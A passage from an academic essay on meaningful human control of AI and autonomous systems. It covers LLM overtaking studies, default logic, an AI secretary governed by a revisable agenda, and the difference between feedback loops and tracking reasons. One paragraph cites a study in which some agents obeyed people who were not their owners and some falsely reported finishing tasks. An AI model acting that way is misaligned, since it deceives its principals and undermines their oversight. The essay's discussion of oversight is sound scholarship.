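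| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, any style of prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons, direct answer | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, separate branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The difference between the first row and the others is the strongest result of the study. The models always obeyed the line without the reasons, but the two larger models usually overtook when they were given the reasons and also told to reason. The researchers always supplied all 13 categories together, so we can't tell which mattered. Removing one category at a time would help to find out. A single sentence saying that traffic rules have exceptions might have had the same effect.

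GPT-4.1 went on to a second round of calibration with three scenes and two lengths of explanation. With the branching prompt and no limit on length, it overtook more often with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away (93 per cent of runs) than on an empty road (77 per cent), and it overtook in 40 per cent of runs with a car behind. When its explanation was limited to a few sentences, it overtook in 97 per cent of runs on the empty road, 0 per cent with the oncoming car, and 3 per cent with the car behind.

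The researchers counted the 93 per cent as agreement with the experts, and chose the branching prompt partly for this reason. But the expert recommendation they cite is for the empty road. Overtaking may still be right, since human drivers overtake cyclists with an average of only about 3.3 seconds to spare, compared with 8.5 seconds here, but the experts would have to judge that separately.

The description of the first round is also inconsistent. According to the method section, the models could explain themselves at any length, but according to the results section, they were limited to a few sentences. This matters because in the second round, GPT-4.1 reasoning step by step on the same empty road overtook in 50 per cent of runs with unlimited explanations and 97 per cent with short ones.

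### Changing the situation

In the second stage, the researchers kept GPT-4.1 and the branching prompt and varied the situation. They used five gaps to the oncoming car, from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, and three following times, from 12 to 24 seconds. They also varied whether there was a car behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and whether the explanation had to be short. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times, which produced 3,600 decisions.

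They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The estimated probability of overtaking was 12.4 per cent in the baseline case, which had a gap of 1.7 seconds, 12 seconds of following, no car behind, no hurry and no limit on the explanation. The table shows how changing one factor affects this probability.

| Change | Probability of overtaking |
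|---|---|
| Gap of 8.5 seconds | 74.3% |
| Car behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 11.9% |
| Short explanation | 0.2% |

The fitted model simplifies what happened. At the shortest gap, the model almost never overtook, and after it had followed for 18 or 24 seconds, the overtaking rate levelled off or fell at the larger gaps. Still, the model clearly responded to the gap, as one would hope. It barely responded to the following time, and the small difference in the table could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). This is a poor result for tracking, because the researchers included following time to represent the driver's delay and the cyclist's discomfort.

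A passenger in a hurry made the model more cautious. The researchers had expected the opposite, since human drivers take more risks under time pressure. That tendency shows what motivates drivers, but the experiment can't establish whether a passenger's hurry is a good reason to pull out in front of an oncoming car.

The requested length of the explanation had the largest effect. Asking for a short explanation divided the odds of overtaking by about 66, while going from the shortest to the longest gap multiplied them by about 20. The researchers suggest that a short answer leaves the model less room to reason. That is plausible, but the length of an explanation is not a reason for or against overtaking a cyclist, so a system that tracked the relevant reasons would make the same decision whatever length was requested.

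Finally, the researchers put the model in charge of a simulated car. It overtook when the road was empty and stayed behind when there was an oncoming car. This confirms that the model's answers can control a car, but it shows little about how the model judges gaps, because the researchers used short explanations to save time, and with those the model hardly ever overtook when there was oncoming traffic anyway. The choice of models also limits the results. The researchers left out newer models because of cost and access, although GPT-5.2 was already available.

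### Two limits of the test

Calibration selects the setup that agrees best with the experts, who chose to overtake in the calibration scene. A model that always overtook would therefore have scored 30 out of 30. The researchers also required the model's answers to state that overtaking was illegal, and all 360 they checked did, but a reckless model could meet that requirement too. Suryana and colleagues accept that they selected for matching decisions and not for good reasoning. They could make the selection more informative by also calibrating on scenes where experts would stay behind, then testing the chosen setup on scenes not used for calibration.

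The second stage is a better safeguard, because a model that always overtook would show no response to the gap. It is less helpful against a model that responds to the gap but misses something else, since it tests only the reasons someone stated and the factors someone chose to vary. If the cyclist stuck out an arm to turn left, an overtaking car could hit her. This would fall under "safety" in the instructions, but no scene includes it, so the results don't show whether the model would respond to it. Categories broad enough to cover almost anything make the list easier to write, but they are less useful for testing the model.

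The model could also respond to the wrong feature in the scenes the researchers included. During the second stage, the picture stayed the same and only the text changed, so the model may have followed the written number of seconds and ignored the picture. A tester could check this by showing an oncoming car that was obviously close while the text gave a long gap. If the model still pulled out, it would be relying on a number that a real car would have to get from another source.

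### Letting drivers judge

Researchers can also rely on judged cases instead of written reasons. In an early example, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed 99 interviews with people testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. A program searched for passages in which words such as "brake" appeared near words such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers then read these passages and counted a driver's reasons as tracked if the car had done what the driver expected.

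Across accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping to a lane, the car tracked drivers' reasons in 41 of the 54 instances in which they felt safe and in none of the 37 in which they felt unsafe. These figures are weaker evidence of a connection than they appear, because safety and tracking were both judged from the same few sentences. A driver who complains that the car braked for no reason, for example, is reporting both a fright and a disappointed expectation.

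In 13 instances, drivers felt safe although the car hadn't tracked their reasons. One driver was impressed when the car moved into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to track because the driver hadn't expected it. But if the driver wanted to make good progress, the car served that more distal reason better than the driver would have. Other drivers felt safe when the car braked too suddenly or too late, because they could easily take over. In those cases, the driver made up for the car's failure to respond.

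A driver's verdict is also a poor way to detect that a car has learned the wrong feature. If a car stops at red lights only because the car in front does, its driver will be satisfied until they are first in the queue. Suryana and colleagues recommend combining interviews with recorded driving data. The recordings would show what the car did, but somebody would still have to find or create a case with a red light and no car in front. Even a well-informed driver can judge only what they see and care about, and the study did not ask any pedestrians.

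The 2026 study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* gave researchers much more control over what happened. Twenty-four drivers repeatedly overtook other vehicles on a simulated country road. They controlled only the steering, and in eight of their drives they shared it with an automated system. In four of these, the driver and the system steered together, and in the other four, the system gave way when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. In each of the eight, the system steered toward a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a crash.

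After each drive, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, such as that the car had understood their intentions. As the researchers had predicted, these ratings were lower when the driver and the system had been turning the wheel in opposite directions (p = 0.001). The researchers had also expected slow reactions to go with a weaker feeling of control, but slow reactions went with a stronger one.

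The ratings of understanding are hard to take literally because the system followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand. It responded to the driver's hands on the wheel, but its path didn't depend on anyone's intentions. A high rating could only mean that the recorded path happened to match what the driver wanted. The researchers knew this, so they didn't ask whether the system's intentions matched the driver's. They present their results as preliminary evidence for the method, drawn from a small group of similar people.

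The study is therefore a useful warning that a system can seem to understand people without adapting its plans to them. A simple test would be to ask half of the drivers to overtake as early as possible and the other half to wait as long as they could. A system that tracked these intentions would plan different paths for the two groups. The recording would fail this test because it would be the same for both groups, however highly they rated it.

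### Learning reasons from corrections

Drivers also judge a system when they correct it, and a machine can learn from these corrections. Calvert assumes that a car run by AI will keep learning and come to follow human reasons better. Whether it does depends on what it learns from each correction. One of the Tesla drivers kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. From this, a car might learn to ignore whatever had made it brake, to brake less on that road, or to brake less whenever that driver was in the car.

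In 2024, Kevin Baum, Lisa Dargasz, Felix Jahn and colleagues proposed an agent that learns moral reasons from a human judge, who corrects it case by case when it goes wrong. The agent revises its reasons in response and stores them as defaults of the kind Horty described, so people can read them. It learns its task through trial and reward, while a separate filter restricts it to actions that conform to the moral reasons it has recognised so far.

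For example, such an agent might be driving a car on a rainy evening when it overtakes a bicycle with a child in a seat behind the rider. The judge says that it should have stayed behind. From this verdict alone, the reason could be the rain, the darkness, the child or any combination of them, which makes seven possibilities. If the judge adds "because there was a child", the agent can adopt the default "if there is a child on the bicycle, stay behind". It learns much faster this way, but only because the judge has stated a reason. Each reason stated like this adds a rule, so specification by judged cases gradually becomes specification by list.

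Later, the car is behind a similar bicycle when an ambulance approaches from behind. The agent stays behind the bicycle, and the judge says it should have overtaken to let the ambulance through. So the agent adds a default about ambulances and gives it priority over the one about children. But perhaps the judge thought so only because the road ahead was clear. A tester can check what the agent has learned by adding an oncoming lorry and leaving everything else the same. If the agent pulls out, it has learned the wrong priority.

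The first default may contain an error that nobody can find by reading it. It contains the word "child", but the agent's camera software may be detecting the child seat, just as the classifier meant to recognise wolves was detecting snow. Testers could show the agent a bicycle with an empty child seat, or change one feature of the original case at a time. With ten yes-or-no features, changing one at a time takes only ten new cases, although it can miss features that matter only in combination.

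Waiting for more corrections is much less reliable, because the judge steps in only when the agent does something wrong. As long as every child it meets is sitting in a seat, an agent that looks for seats rather than children makes no mistakes, so the judge never corrects it. The first correction might come only after the agent has passed too close to a seven-year-old riding her own bicycle.

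## Tracking reasons about reasons, and tracking procedures

Designers could also tell a machine which reasons to ignore, which to put first and when to ask somebody. People often give each other such instructions, and a new secretary can follow the instruction "ignore anyone who claims to be an old friend of mine" without a theory of friendship. Perhaps nobody has to specify moral reasons for a machine if it tracks higher-order reasons, which are reasons about other reasons, or follows a good procedure for handling reasons. This proposal is a reconstruction, since different authors defend parts of it.

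### Colin's promise

The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished first-order reasons, which count for or against an action, from second-order reasons, which are reasons to act for a reason or to refrain from doing so. In his example, Colin must decide whether to send his son to a private school, which would give the boy a good education but undermine support for public education. Colin has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests. The promise is what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, and does not itself count for or against the school.

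Excluding a reason is different from outweighing it. Colin may go on thinking that the harm to public education is more serious than the benefit to his son, but he has promised not to decide on that basis. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, represents a simplified version of the case with three defaults:

- d₁: the school provides a good education → send him
- d₂: sending him would undermine public education → don't send him
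- d₃: d₂ has nothing to do with the son's welfare → ignore d₂

Once d₃ excludes d₂ from consideration, nothing can trigger d₂, however high its priority. Only d₁ still bears on the choice, so Colin should send his son to the school.

Some philosophers think that excluding a reason is just giving it no weight. Horty once developed a theory that excluded every default whose priority fell below a threshold, but he now has a counterexample. A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel orders him to ignore the major. If the colonel's order worked by pushing the major's order below a threshold, the captain's order would fall below it too, because a captain ranks lower than a major. But the soldier should obey the captain. In other cases, excluding a reason does exclude weaker ones. If a very reliable mathematician says that a colleague is too unreliable to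 trust, we shouldn't trust anyone less reliable than that colleague either. So a designer who tells a system to ignore one reason may also have to specify whether it should ignore weaker ones.

An exclusion can be easier to test than other reasons. Suppose the research leader tells her AI secretary to ignore how famous people are when it arranges meetings. A tester can send two requests that differ only in the sender's fame and compare the answers, without needing a view on what justifies a meeting. The tester should also vary the clues to fame, such as a list of prizes under the signature, since the agent might respond to those instead.

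Daniel Whiting rejects second-order reasons altogether because he thinks we can't choose which reasons to act for. This is less of a problem for machines, because designers can often choose what information a machine receives. They could remove the names and signatures before the agent reads the requests.

Someone still has to decide how much an exclusionary reason excludes. Raz thinks that some obligations are "protected reasons", which combine a first-order reason to do something with a reason not to act on certain reasons against it. But Heuer (2023) points out in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that obligations can still be defeated. If I have promised to meet a friend for lunch and an elderly relative urgently needs help, the relative's need may defeat my obligation. The promise might exclude my not feeling like going out, but not my relative's need. To build this promise into a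 machine, an engineer would have to specify which reasons it excludes, and that requires the kind of moral judgement she was hoping to avoid.

An exclusionary reason also can't settle what to do by itself. If we delete d₁, Colin knows he should ignore the effect on public education, but not whether to choose the school.

### A deadline and a student

Higher-order reasons can also rank other reasons. The research leader had herself fixed the priority between the two defaults her secretary used when deciding whether to decline a journalist's request. In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty also lets an agent work out priorities by default reasoning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes such priorities as set by reasons themselves, which makes them depend on context.

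Take the day on which a funder expects a report and a student urgently needs help. The agent has to decide whether to keep the leader's afternoon free. We need four statements:

- F: the funder expects the report today.
- U: a student urgently asks to see the leader this afternoon.
- H: the student will lose his place at the university unless he sees her today.
- K: the agent keeps the afternoon free for the report.

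Write d₂ < d₁ for "d₁ has priority over d₂". The leader gives the agent five defaults:

- d₁: F → K
- d₂: U → not K
- d₃: F → (d₂ < d₁)
- d₄: H → (d₁ < d₂)
- d₅: always → (d₃ < d₄)

At first, the agent knows only F and U. These facts trigger d₁, d₂ and d₃, but not d₄. Because d₃ gives the deadline priority over the request, d₁ defeats d₂. The agent concludes K and turns the student down.

Then it learns H, which triggers d₄. Now d₃ and d₄ conflict over which of the first two defaults has priority. By d₅, d₄ has priority over d₃ and defeats it, so d₂ has priority over d₁ and defeats it. The agent concludes not K and offers the student a meeting.

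The new fact reversed the decision by changing the ranking, although both first-order defaults stayed the same. Without d₅, the logic would leave the second case unsettled.

In this example, the higher-order defaults don't save the leader any work, because she wrote three of them when one exception to d₁ would have been enough. They can save work when they are more general. Suppose she has ten kinds of obligation, which makes 45 pairs that might conflict. She could adopt the rule that obligations that can't wait come before those that can, and then decide which ones can wait. If five can and five can't, she has made ten decisions and ranked 25 of the 45 pairs. The other 20 still need ranking, and they include the hardest cases, in which neither obligation can wait.

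The first-order defaults are also necessary here. Without d₁ and d₂, the agent has a rule for ranking two reasons but no reason to do anything. Rules about reasons can shorten a list of moral reasons, but the list must still contain some reasons for those rules to apply to.

Unlike a ranking of reasons, an instruction to obey somebody can be followed without first-order reasons of one's own. A soldier can do whatever the colonel orders without them, and so can an agent that does whatever the research leader tells it. The research leader has the reasons, and the agent needs only a way of finding out what she has decided. This makes procedures more promising than rankings for someone who wants to leave moral reasons unspecified.

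### The pilot's other task

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 account of meaningful human control already includes a duty concerning other duties, which they call a meta-task responsibility. One example is the pilot's duty to check beforehand that he will be able to overrule the collision avoidance system when he ought to. If he skips the check and then can't prevent a crash, he may still be responsible for it, just as a drunk driver is responsible for an accident because of her earlier decision to drink. But the pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he made his checks and one of them didn't, the responsibility may lie with that person.

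This duty requires the pilot to make sure that he will be able to act for certain reasons. That is not quite a second-order reason in Raz's sense, which is a reason to act, or not to act, for another reason. More importantly, the duty falls on users and operators. It shows that human control can depend on someone attending to reasons about reasons, but not that a machine could track only those reasons.

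Engineers could automate part of the check, for example by having the cockpit test its override switch before every flight. But a working switch is not enough if it becomes available too late for the situations where the pilot ought to use it. To design a better self-test, somebody would have to know which situations those are.

The research leader has the same duty, and she can fulfil it without a general rule. Before going on holiday, she could ask a student to send the agent a desperate message and see whether the agent passes it on. She has to recognise that this message is urgent, but she doesn't have to define urgency. So the meta-task requires her to judge cases, which is much less demanding than listing moral reasons.

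### Following NATO's procedure

In a 2016 chapter, Roorda argued that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control if the commanders who deploy it have followed an appropriate targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Others had insisted that a human must decide to start each individual attack shortly before it happens, but Roorda argued that no one needs to be involved at that stage.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out his reasoning as two cases. If commanders follow the procedure properly, they will use the weapon only in circumstances where it can behave according to their intentions and reasons. If they use it in other circumstances, its behaviour can be traced to their conscious and culpable decision. In both cases, the weapon is under meaningful human control and somebody is responsible.

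They agree that a person can control an event from far away and long beforehand. They also think that social and legal rules help determine who is in control. But they object that Roorda seems to assume existing practices will be enough for any future weapon.

Their objection rests on the tracing condition, which requires somebody to understand both the weapon and her own responsibility for it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. She would have to compare its range, accuracy and explosive power with those of human-operated weapons, and judge whether it can comply with the law in that particular place. She would also have to decide how much supervision it needs, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators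 are trained. Official rules can require her to assess all this, but they can't ensure that she is able to, and people who rely on computers may also feel less responsible for the results. A commander could therefore follow the whole procedure and still fail the tracing condition.

Roorda's argument also has a gap on the tracking side. If "following the procedure" just means completing its steps, a commander might follow it and still be wrong about whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. If it means completing the steps *properly*, the commander has to get that judgement right, and the procedure doesn't contain the answer. It specifies only that she must make the judgement and when. This is still useful, because no engineer has to write down what "excessive" means.

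But she is judging the situation she expects. If a bus full of children stops beside the target after the launch, the procedure is already over and the weapon may be unable to respond. Commanders can reduce this risk by limiting the area and the time in which the weapon may attack. The longer the weapon operates alone, the more of the relevant reasons it has to track itself.

Roorda's second case has the same problem as the case of the unlawful commander, who is to blame for her attack even though her weapon doesn't respond to the reasons against it.

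### Terms for a secretary

An AI agent may work for months, so Baum and colleagues propose a procedure that continues while the agent runs. The procedure centers on a normative agenda, a revisable statement of the terms on which a person delegates to the agent. The agenda has four kinds of content, shown here with invented examples.

| Content | What it states | Example for the secretary |
|---|---|---|
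| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Keep the leader's mornings free for research |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, data and people are off limits | Never send unpublished data to a company |
| Considerations | Values, commitments and norms for cases that the rules don't settle | Supervising students matters more than publicity |
| Escalation triggers | When to consult a human or hand over to one | Ask before refusing the same person twice |

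The leader goes through a cycle of three phases. In the specification phase, she writes the agenda, starting from the norms that come with her job, and may first test a draft in a simulation. In the runtime phase, the agent works under the agenda. In the inspection phase, she examines what the agent did, with help from software and from people its actions affected, and then revises the agenda. The cycle can run at several speeds, from approving a single action that the agent flags to rewriting the whole agenda when she changes jobs. Whether this is more than an ordinary control loop is a separate question.

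Baum and colleagues claim that this method makes complete specification unnecessary. They want the agenda to show what the leader hasn't decided. Inspection can then reveal commitments she never thought to write down, such as how much she cares about the students her secretary has been crowding out.

This is more realistic than asking her to think of everything on the first day. But it depends on her noticing the pattern, and that could be difficult. Suppose the agent handles 1,200 messages in a working week. Among them are 20 requests for meetings from students, of which it declines 14, and 60 from other people, of which it declines 18. If the leader spent 20 seconds on every message, inspection would take her almost seven hours, so she reads a random five per cent instead. The chance that her sample contains none of the 14 refusals to students is

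0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49.

There is about an 85 per cent chance that it contains at most one. In most such weeks she would see nothing wrong, because each refusal looks reasonable by itself.

Baum and colleagues therefore require the software to be able to combine information about many actions. If it grouped requests by type of sender, the leader would see that the agent had declined 70 per cent of the students and 30 per cent of everyone else. But someone has to choose that grouping, and if the agent were instead turning away people who write in poor English, the same breakdown might look normal.

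Once the leader has found the pattern, she still has to work out what to change. The default "decline requests at short notice" may be bad, or it may only need an exception for students. In his review of *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason asks how to distinguish evidence against a default from an exception to it, and isn't sure that anyone has a good answer. She may have to judge for herself how far to generalise from the 14 refusals.

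The students could help, because they know what they lost when they were refused. But they have to know that an agent turned them away, and some may be afraid to complain about their supervisor. Baum and colleagues say that affected people need recognised standing to object and the resources to do so, and that the agent's design can't supply these.

A clearly stated limit is no use if the agent doesn't follow it. Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make working agents fail and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some reported completing tasks they hadn't completed. Baum and colleagues think that if nobody can build high-risk agents that meet their requirements, people should keep the requirements and postpone using such agents.

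Documents can also create the appearance of control. A busy leader might sign an inspection report every Friday without reading the table. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger and don't think their method removes it.

### When to ask

Telling the agent to ask a human when the stakes are high might be the simplest way to avoid specifying moral reasons, but the agent would still need a standard for high stakes, which requires some idea of what matters and to whom. If it is also told to ask when it isn't sure whether the stakes are high, it needs a standard for being unsure enough. Each new instruction seems to need another to specify when it applies, so the agent can never start the procedure.

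The ranking of defaults has the same structure. We needed d₃ and d₄ to rank the first two defaults, and then d₅ to rank d₃ and d₄. The ranking stopped there only because the leader asserted d₅ without giving a further reason.

Instructions about when to ask can also be circular. Let A be "the agent handles this request alone". Suppose the leader writes a default that always supports A, then adds one with higher priority: if A, then not A. She means that the agent should ask whenever it would otherwise act alone. A person would understand this, but the logic has no acceptable set of conclusions. If the agent accepts A, the second default defeats the first, which was its only reason to accept A. If it doesn't accept A, nothing triggers the second default, so the first still applies and the agent should accept A. Horty uses a pair of defaults with this form to show that some theories have no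 solution. The leader could have avoided the problem by writing "always ask", but then the agent would have very little to do.

One reply to the regress is that the leader can stop it with a crude standard. She could tell the agent to ask before it sends any attachment outside the university. The agent can apply this rule without judging the stakes, because it only has to check for an attachment and an outside address. It will ask about some harmless attachments and miss secrets in the text of a message. Whether to accept these mistakes is a moral judgement, but the leader makes it once, before the agent starts work.

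A standard for asking can also be much rougher than a standard for acting. Let p be the probability that the agent would make the wrong decision alone, and let L be the resulting harm, measured in the minutes the leader would give up to prevent it. If answering a question takes her one minute, the agent should ask when pL is greater than 1. The numbers below are invented. The last column shows the range of pL if the leader's estimate of L were ten times too high or too low.

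| Decision | p | L | pL | Range of pL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a newsletter | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Decline a student's request | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0.4 to 40 |
| Send a manuscript to a stranger | 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 6 to 600 |

The agent should ask about the manuscript but not the newsletter, even if the leader has badly misjudged the harm, so the regress matters little in clear cases. The student's case requires a better estimate because the range includes values on both sides of 1. The agent also needs a reasonable estimate of p, and it may be most confident when it has overlooked something.

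This calculation treats each decision separately, which is a mistake in the secretary's case. A student who misses one meeting can come next week, but one who misses every meeting for a term may fail the course. The harm of 14 refusals can be far more than 14 times the harm of one. Baum and colleagues include signs of drift across many actions among their escalation triggers. The leader could tell the agent to alert her if it declines students more than twice as often as other people. In the invented week, the agent would alert her, since 70 per cent is more than twice 30 per cent.

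To set that trigger, she must already suspect that students might lose out. A more general trigger would compare every group of correspondents with the rest. If there are 20 groups, and each comparison has a five per cent chance of a false alarm in a normal week, she will get one false alarm a week on average. That seems acceptable if it means she doesn't have to guess which group will suffer. She still has to choose the groups, but listing them is much easier than listing everything she owes to each of them.

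### Whether a procedure can make its result right

Even if the agent perfectly follows the procedure the leader chose, we can still ask whether the agent did the right thing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished several ways a procedure can relate to a just result.

His example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. If equal slices are fair, we can let one person cut the cake and take the last piece. She will cut equal slices to get the largest share she can. Here we know what a fair result is without looking at the procedure, and we have a procedure that reliably produces it.

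A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but even a careful court sometimes gets this wrong. In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for the right result apart from the procedure itself. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is.

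These distinctions create a dilemma for anyone who hopes that tracking a procedure can replace tracking moral reasons. If the procedure is pure, whatever it produces counts as right. The secretary that followed its agenda then did nothing wrong when it crowded out the students, and the leader has nothing to correct. The emptiness problem also returns, because any system that runs its own procedure would track the right response by definition. If the procedure isn't pure, an independent standard determines whether its results are right, and somebody has to specify that standard, which means specifying the moral reasons.

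Baum and colleagues don't discuss this dilemma, but their account fits an imperfect procedure best. When the agent does harm, they ask whether the leader's agenda was adequate to her role. That question would make no sense if the agenda determined what was right. They also say she must answer for harms within the scope of her role even if her agenda and inspections were faultless. This doesn't mean she is to blame, because she may have a good justification.

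A defender can reply that an independent standard needn't be written down. Nobody has a complete list of everything that could show a defendant to be guilty, yet appeal courts sometimes find that a trial went wrong. Similarly, the leader can look at the 14 refusals and see that something is wrong without a formula for how to treat students. She still has to specify her judgement of these cases, but she can do so after the agent has acted.

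The reply is partly right, but the comparison with trials is imperfect. Everyone in a courtroom can agree that the guilty person is the one who did it, and disagree only about whether the defendant did. Two research leaders may know exactly what the agent did and still disagree about whether it was wrong. Someone then has to decide whose judgement counts, and we can't use the procedure to settle this without assuming that it picks the right judge. Judgements made afterwards also don't help the first students who lose out.

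Pure procedures are more useful when the moral reasons leave a choice open. If two students have equally good claims to the last meeting of the day, the agent can toss a coin, and neither has a complaint about the result. Nobody has to find a reason for preferring one student to the other, though somebody still has to decide that their claims are equally good and that a coin toss is a fair way to choose.

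Rawls also described a mixed case, which he called quasi-pure procedural justice. Justice may rule out some laws without selecting one of the rest. Any of the remaining laws is then just if a legislature enacts it under a just constitution. The leader could similarly require that every student who asks for a meeting gets one within two weeks, and let the agent fill the calendar in the order requests arrive. A tester can check the two-week limit and the order without working out the best calendar.

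The limit is still a moral judgement about what the leader owes her students, and she has to set it before the agent can follow it. Nothing has gone wrong if a student gets a meeting on Thursday because somebody else wrote first and took Tuesday, but something has if he has been waiting for three weeks, even if the agent kept to the order of the requests.

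## The objection that formal tracking is loop-based control again

Suppose the research leader's agent checks every evening how long each student has waited for a meeting, and moves anyone close to the two-week limit to the front of the queue. A thermostat does much the same when it compares a room's temperature with a target and acts to close the gap. If engineers can only state the tracking condition by turning reasons into targets, they may have ended up with loop-based control again, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to improve on.

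### Two kinds of loop

In debates about weapons and AI, the loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. People describe human control by the human's position relative to this loop. A human in the loop must approve each action beforehand. A human on the loop watches the system and can stop it. An off-the-loop system runs without human approval or supervision. Baum and colleagues also describe a newer category, human-over-the-loop, in which people have power over the system's goals and constraints.

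Lawmakers think in similar terms. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, disregard their output and stop them. Baum and colleagues say that such rules usually assume a human in or on the loop, though they think that setting an agent's terms in advance is arguably compatible with Article 14 too. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

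Engineers also use "loop" for a feedback controller. Someone chooses a reference value r, a sensor measures the actual value y, and the controller acts to reduce the error

e = r − y.

If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the error is 2 and the thermostat turns the heating on. It then keeps measuring, and when the room reaches 20, the error is zero and it turns the heating off.

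A person who uses a thermostat is in the loop because she chooses r, and she is also on the loop if she monitors the heating and can switch it off.

### The father and the grandmother

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several reasons why presence in the loop is not sufficient for control. A person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the morally more important ones. She may lack the information or the options to use her influence well. Even if her deliberate actions make a large difference, she may be in no psychological state to respond properly, or may not understand what the machine can do. They compare systems that don't track reasons to people under the influence of potent drugs, whose minds still cause their behaviour but without the rational control that makes someone responsible. Courts may also struggle to convict somebody merely because she was at the controls,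 since criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

They also deny that a human must be close to an act to control it, which is why they partly agreed with Roorda about NATO's targeting procedure. Roff and Moyes, in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, had left open how far away the human can be.

Suppose a father is sitting beside the thermostat with headphones on while his daughter shivers in the next room. Her grandmother, 300 kilometres away, sees her on a video call and turns up the heating with an app. The grandmother has better control of the temperature than the father, although he has the better position in the loop.

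Close human control can still help. Calvert describes surgical robots that copy the movements of a surgeon's hands, while the surgeon supervises and can take over at any time. If she sees unexpected bleeding, she stops, and so does the robot. This very tight loop works well because the surgeon responds to reasons from moment to moment.

### From reasons to reference values

The objection starts from a formal tracking test that someone can run. The test needs a right response for each situation, to compare with what the system does. Scoring a match as 0 and a mismatch as 1 gives an error signal, and engineers can adjust the system until errors are rare. People may have thought hard about the right responses, but they finish before the comparison starts. From then on, the reasons are fixed reference values and the human is the person who set them.

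So supporters of the reasons account seem to face a dilemma. If they leave the reasons unstated, nobody can verify that a system tracks them. If they encode the reasons, tracking becomes error reduction. The person in control then sets a target and leaves a machine to pursue it, although supporters promised a richer kind of control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven invite this reading when they compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer and to a tracker fund, which follows a stock market index. If a few technology companies grow to a third of the index, a customer who bought the fund to spread her risk will have a third of her money in those companies. The fund no longer tracks her reason for buying it, even though it still tracks the index perfectly.

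Orders can come apart from reasons in the same way. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, discuss a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, who calls it "robust tracking control". Roughly, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

- If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
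- If she did not give the order, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

This has the same form as the tracking condition, with an order in place of a reason. A weapon could follow the order perfectly even when the reason for it no longer applies.

The thermostat shows what goes wrong. Suppose that two parents set it to 20 degrees, which is normally right for their family. During the night their daughter falls ill and needs a room at 23 degrees. Let n be the temperature that the family has most reason to want. Then the room's real shortfall is

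n − y = (n − r) + (r − y).

With n = 23, r = 20 and y = 20, this is 3 + 0 = 3. The thermostat can only reduce the second bracket, because it tracks the setting and not the reason for the setting. That bracket is already zero, so a better sensor or a more powerful boiler would make no difference.

The objection is slightly wrong to equate tracking with feedback. A street lamp that comes on when a sensor detects that it is getting dark satisfies the tracking conditionals for darkness, but it has no feedback loop, because it doesn't measure whether the street is bright enough afterwards. Somebody still chose how dark it has to be before the lamp comes on, and that choice may stop matching the reason for it. A fixed value that stands in for a reason causes the trouble, whether or not there is a loop.

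### What the critics say

The objection is a reconstruction. Several critics of meaningful human control raise related worries, but they don't argue that formal tracking amounts to a feedback loop.

Ekelhof comes closest to a general complaint about the concept of meaningful human control. In a 2018 post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, she compares several versions of the concept and finds that they mostly differ at the margins. She also thinks that discussions of it are usually too narrow. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she writes that nobody knows what the concept means in practice. After looking at how armed forces operate, she concludes that it is "not the only, or the best, approach" to describing the human role. Calvert reports her view that control in the military is distributed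 among many people, so a human can have control without a direct link to the weapon. Supporters of the reasons account can accept this, because they also look beyond the person at the trigger.

Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, points out that most policy proposals for AI-enabled weapons rely heavily on meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment. She argues that policy-makers need a careful taxonomy of the various ways humans can exert such control. Her argument would support distinguishing the person who sets a target from the person who judges an attack, but it doesn't imply that tracking consists only of setting a target.

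Nathan Wood criticises the demand for a human in the decision process, arguing that militaries can permissibly use some off-the-loop weapons. This challenges people who identify meaningful control with a position in the loop, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't identify it that way.

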